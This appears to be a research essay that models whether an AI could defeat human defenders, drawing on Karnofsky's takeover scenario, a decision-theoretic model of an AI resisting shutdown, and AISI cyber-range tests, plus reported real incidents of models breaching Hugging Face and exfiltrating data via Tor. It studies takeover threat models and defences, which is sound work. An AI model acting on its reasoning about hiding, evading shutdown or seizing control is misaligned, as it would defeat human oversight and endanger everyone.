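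The best reply is that extinction is the wrong test, because an AI could take control of the world's governments and leave most people alive. It would then need neither a perfect weapon nor, at first, a way to manage without human maintainers. The requirements are also somewhat correlated. A system able to design a pathogen is probably also good at deceiving people, so multiplying the chances as if they were independent makes the attack look harder than it is. But not all the requirements depend on intelligence. Keeping power stations running takes physical labour and spare parts, which even a more intelligent system would have to obtain.

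In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers, even if each were no more capable than a skilled person working remotely. He supposes for the sake of argument that they coordinate to do so. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware until there were billions of them.

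Karnofsky argues that the copies could keep people from switching off their servers by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by making a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. From a safe headquarters, they could then build weapons or infiltrate other computers. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in revolutions quickly start fighting once they see a chance of winning together. Officers in a coup behave similarly.

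His scenario still has several fronts. The copies have to find allies, secure a headquarters, stay hidden while they build up strength and then defeat whatever people send against them. The scenario also depends heavily on the assumption that all the copies coordinate. If different companies' systems had different aims, or if many of them reported the plot, the attacker would have fewer copies and the defenders more.

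A third view is that an AI needs only one decisive route to win, so the defenders have to hold every domain in which a single victory would be decisive. They would need both vaccines and good computer security, for example, if an AI could win either with a pathogen or by seizing weapons through computer networks. Their own AI systems would also have to obey the law, while a hostile system could steal money and break into servers. But the defenders have legal access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, which a hostile system would have to obtain by fraud or in secret.

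These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a decisive route can itself be a long chain. Suppose there are three routes with five stages each, and the AI has a 50% chance of success at each stage of a route. With one route, it succeeds 3% of the time. With three separate routes, it succeeds 9% of the time. If it can switch routes at every stage, it needs only one of three methods to work each time, and it succeeds 51% of the time.

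Whether methods are interchangeable can matter more than the number of routes. RAND's stages for a pathogen are of little use to an AI trying to launch missiles. The methods for Karnofsky's stages are much more interchangeable, since bribing an official, hacking a server or renting a warehouse might each give the AI somewhere to operate.

### Calculating the required advantage

The next table gives the value of R at which the AI has an even chance of winning, if the fronts are independent and the AI makes a single attempt. The last column shows R divided by 0.01, for an AI with 1% of the defenders' resources.

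| Fronts | Defender multiplier d | Decisiveness r | R for a 50% chance | Effectiveness needed per unit of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any | 1 | 100 times the defenders' |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 2,000 times |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 139 | 13,900 times |
| 10 | 10 | 2, defenders spread evenly | 12 | 1,200 times |
| 10 | 10 | 2, defenders mass in secret on one front | 32 | 3,200 times |

No accepted scale converts intelligence into effective effort, so nobody can say whether a given AI system would have an advantage of 100 times, let alone 13,900. The values of d are also illustrative. A d of 10 is higher than the battle records suggest for ordinary defensive positions, but much lower than the figures for games between strong chess players in which one starts without a knight.

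Decisiveness has the largest effect when the other conditions are bad for the attacker, because halving r squares R. With ten fronts and d = 10, Hwang's estimate of r for the seventeenth century (0.70) gives an R of about 1,160. The estimate for the Second World War (3.42) gives an R of 4.2 if the defenders spread evenly. Neither period is a good guide to a conflict with an AI, but the difference shows that we can say little about R without knowing r.

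The advantage an attacker needs also depends on how many routes there are and whether it can switch between them. With five fronts, d = 3 and r = 1, it needs an R of 20 if there is a single route. If there are three separate routes and the defenders have to spread themselves over all of them, the attacker can put everything into one and needs an R of about 7. If it can switch routes at every stage, it needs an R of about 3.

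### What counts as the AI's share?

The 1% in the table is an example, and Karnofsky's figures suggest a much larger share. Several hundred million copies, each as productive as one person, would do as much work as 5 to 10% of all working-age people. Even in the easiest case, where R is 1, the copies would have to be 10 to 20 times as effective as the people they faced to have an equal chance of winning if everyone else resisted full time.

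But everyone else would not resist full time. If they put 1% of their labour into the defence, the copies would have 5 to 10 times as much labour as the defenders. The copies would then need to be only two to four times as effective per head with five fronts and d = 3, or 14 to 28 times as effective with ten fronts and d = 10. The effectiveness they need therefore varies by a factor of up to a hundred, depending on how quickly people notice the danger and mobilise.

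This comparison counts only labour. People would also start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, including the ones that supply the copies' electricity. An AI discovered early might have far less than 1% of the resources that matter.

### Shared weaknesses and second chances

The next table shows how R changes at r = 1 if there is a 30% chance that the fronts share a weakness, or if the attacker gets five attempts. R is the ratio of efforts in each attempt.

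| Conditions | R, five fronts and d = 3 | R, ten fronts and d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fronts, one attempt | 20 | 139 |
| Possible shared weakness, one attempt | 13 | 85 |
| Independent fronts, five attempts | 5.9 | 44 |
| Five attempts, shared weakness there throughout or not at all | 4.2 | 32 |
| Five attempts, new chance of a shared weakness each time | 2.0 | 7.6 |

In the hardest case, five attempts reduce R by about two thirds, or by almost 95% if each attempt brings a new chance of a shared weakness. New weaknesses are plausible in computer networks, where software changes all the time, but less plausible in an army's command structure.

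Some evidence suggests that computer networks share many weaknesses. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports British figures showing that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and exploitation of remote services. An attacker that became much better at those four would have an advantage against thousands of organisations. But it may still need a separate phishing email or stolen password for each one, so it could not necessarily bring them all down at once.

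It is unclear whether an AI would get five attempts. An AI that fails to break into one company may try another. But if it fails to overthrow a government, people would presumably search every data centre that could be running it, unless nobody could tell that an AI was responsible.

### What if the defenders have AI too?

If AI tools make the defenders ten times as effective, the attacker has to be ten times as effective as before to keep the same ratio. In the case with five fronts and 1% of the resources, the attacker would need to be 20,000 times as effective as the defenders were without AI.

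That assumes the defenders' AI systems keep working for them. Karnofsky worries most about AI systems all over the world coordinating, including those that people are using for help. Suppose that AI provides 90% of the defenders' effective effort and all of it switches to the attacker's side. With five fronts and d = 3, the attacker then has to supply only 1.1 times the original defence's effort itself, instead of 20 times. If AI provided 95%, the attacker would have to supply only about 6% of the original defence's effort.

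With ten fronts and d = 10, the attacker would still need about 13 times the original effort in the first case and 6 times in the second. If AI systems had provided 90% of the defenders' effort and then stopped working, without helping the attacker, R would fall from 20 to 2.

The defenders' AI systems therefore strengthen them but are also a shared weakness, particularly if many are copies of one model. Using several unrelated models and keeping people able to do essential jobs would limit the damage, but would make everyday operations somewhat less efficient.

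### Would an AI wait for even odds?

An AI that people are about to switch off has less to lose from a failed attempt to seize control. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a system that earns a reward in every period it keeps running and values each period's reward at 99% of the one before. People have a 1% chance of shutting it down in each period. If it cooperates, its expected total reward is worth about 50 times a single period's reward. If it seizes control at once, the total is worth 99 times a single period's reward, minus any losses from the confrontation.

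Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, so the model gives no information about R. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that failure leaves the system with nothing, and that confrontation has no other downside. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50/99, or about 51%. The table repeats this calculation for other shutdown risks and also gives the R needed with five fronts, d = 3 and r = 1.

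| Chance of shutdown in each period | Chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 176 |
| 1% | 51% | 21 |
| 10% | 9% | 4.9 |

A system that expected its developer to replace it soon might therefore act while still weak, and would usually fail. If many systems were in that position, people would probably see failed attempts before a successful one. A system that expected no such replacement would wait until it was much stronger, and people might have no warning.

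The model applies only to a system that cares about its own continued reward and doesn't mind harming people. Saklakov represents a well-aligned system by giving confrontation such a large penalty that it is never worthwhile.

### What have tests on simulated networks found?

The most direct evidence on this question comes from computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

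AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

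If the 32 steps are independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 implies a 96.3% chance of success at each step (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3), and finishing 6 times in 10 implies 98.4%. Reducing the chance of failure at each step from 3.7% to 1.6% was therefore enough to double the rate of complete takeovers. Long chains protect a network well against an attacker that occasionally fails a step, but much less well once failures are very rare.

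The samples are so small that three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The steps also don't look equally hard. With a 96.3% chance of completing each step, the model should have completed an average of 18 steps in April, but it averaged 22, so its failures came later than the simple calculation predicts. The models can also retry a step until their computing budget runs out, and their results were still improving at the largest budget AISI used.

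Neither range had any active defenders. In April the network also had no defensive tools, and the AI model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. This is a serious gap for a contest model, because the defender made no effort during the attack. We can learn something from the results about the head start b (the obstacles already in place), but almost nothing about d or r.

### A harder network

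AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has three separate administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its computers. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

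Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. A record of 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. Still, AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

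Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An attacker could afford thousands of attempts at those prices, so it is clearly wrong to assume a single attempt for this kind of attack, unless detection prevents further attempts.

Several things made the range easier than a well-run company's network. Help Net Security lists them:

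- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against cyberattacks.
- An error in a router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without passwords.
- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates.
- Nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and no AI system was doing so either.

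The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Some of these differences could favour the defenders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He adds that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

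A successful attack on a network also falls far short of giving the attacker power over an institution. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. That is a serious attack, but a government can lose online services for days without losing control of its army, courts or budget.

### Would anyone notice in time?

A security team limits how long the attacker has. The next table gives the chance that the model finishes before defenders catch it and throw it out, assuming that they have a fixed chance of doing so each hour and that every run lasts as long as the median run on Zero Energy.

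| Chance of being caught each hour | GPT-6 Astra, 42.6 hours | GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 86% |
| 5% | 11% | 45% |
| 20% | Under 0.01% | 3% |

The two models did equally well on the undefended range, but at 5% an hour the faster one would succeed four times as often. The hourly rates are invented, because AISI's tests did not measure detection, and a model that tried to avoid detection would probably take longer. But the calculation shows that speed can substitute for skill or numbers, and that a very good security team could defeat either model most of the time.

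In Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh similarly says that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. He also estimates that models with published weights, which anyone can download and run, will reach this level of capability during 2027.

Two incidents in July 2026 involved real defenders. A combination of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. AISI's ranges had no security team, but Hugging Face is a working technology company, so the lack of a security team can't be the only reason the models succeeded. Any detection came too late to keep the models out of the database.

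The other incident happened at AISI itself. On 28 July its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They already knew they were running a dangerous test, but some data had still left before they responded. Soon afterwards the NCSC warned that detecting incidents after the fact will not be enough by itself, and called for real-time oversight.

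### Does AI help cyber attackers more than defenders?

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the defender, nine that it favours the attacker, and 48 claims about the character of such conflict, and considers how AI might change each. He concludes that AI will strengthen some advantages, weaken some and leave others unchanged.

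The disagreement over structure also appears in his two lists. He lists as an advantage for defenders that attackers must get through all the defences, and as an advantage for attackers that they need to succeed only once. These can both be true of the same network, because it may have many ways in, each protected by several layers of defence. AI that finds flaws quickly helps attackers find a way in, while AI that monitors the network helps defenders stop intruders before they get through the remaining layers.

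Some of the other items fit the models less well. Defenders design the network and can observe it, but they also face more bureaucracy and must keep their systems working while they fix them. If an AI system finds a flaw in an hour and the owner needs a month to approve the repair, faster discovery helps the attacker even when both sides have the same tools. Haigh's advice to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, addresses this delay.

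Defenders have made some progress with AI. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes used advanced models to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems. In a two-week exercise on a copy of its research platform, AISI found and repaired a flaw that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has a blueprint for a national defence system that would use AI agents to respond at machine speed, according to LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good*.

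These examples show that defenders can use the same tools, but not that they are keeping up. A thousand repairs would fix most of 1,100 flaws but only 1% of 100,000. Defenders who get new models first also have limited time to use them before freely downloadable models catch up. In tests during 2025, AISI found that freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber skills, and by July 2026 it found a narrower gap.

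### From test scores to effective effort

One way to try to convert test results into effective effort is to compare two models on the same tests. At r = 1, the odds of success rise by the same factor as effective effort if the obstacles stay the same. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' cyber abilities, gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on two sets of tests. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a full attack.

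| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 times |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 times |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 times |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 times |

The same improvement in a model was therefore equivalent to multiplying effort by 2.4 to 10.5, depending on the test. At r = 2 the range would be 1.6 to 3.2. The increase is too large to calculate on Zero Energy, where one model never succeeded and the other always did, and it does not show up on the Elite challenges. A single number can't describe the gap between two models at one kind of work, so it is unlikely to describe the gap between an AI and a government across hacking, persuasion, logistics and war.

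Task length is another possible measure of an AI's advantage. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the chance of failure per hour of work is constant, doubling the length halves the failure rate, which at r = 1 is roughly equivalent to doubling effective effort. At that pace, a hundredfold gain in effective effort would take about two and a half years.

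This should not be read as a forecast, because the tasks have no opponent and the defenders' tools would be improving over the same period. AISI also notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily does others that people find hard. The two newest models AISI had tested at the time succeeded so often at the longest tasks that the tests could hardly measure their ability.

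The attacker's spending is hard to estimate even without AI. Lohn cites an earlier study of his in which estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations varied by a factor of a million. Part of that range presumably reflects the difference between a simple fraud and a state's most elaborate sabotage. But the easiest and hardest cases in the first table of R differ only by a factor of 139.
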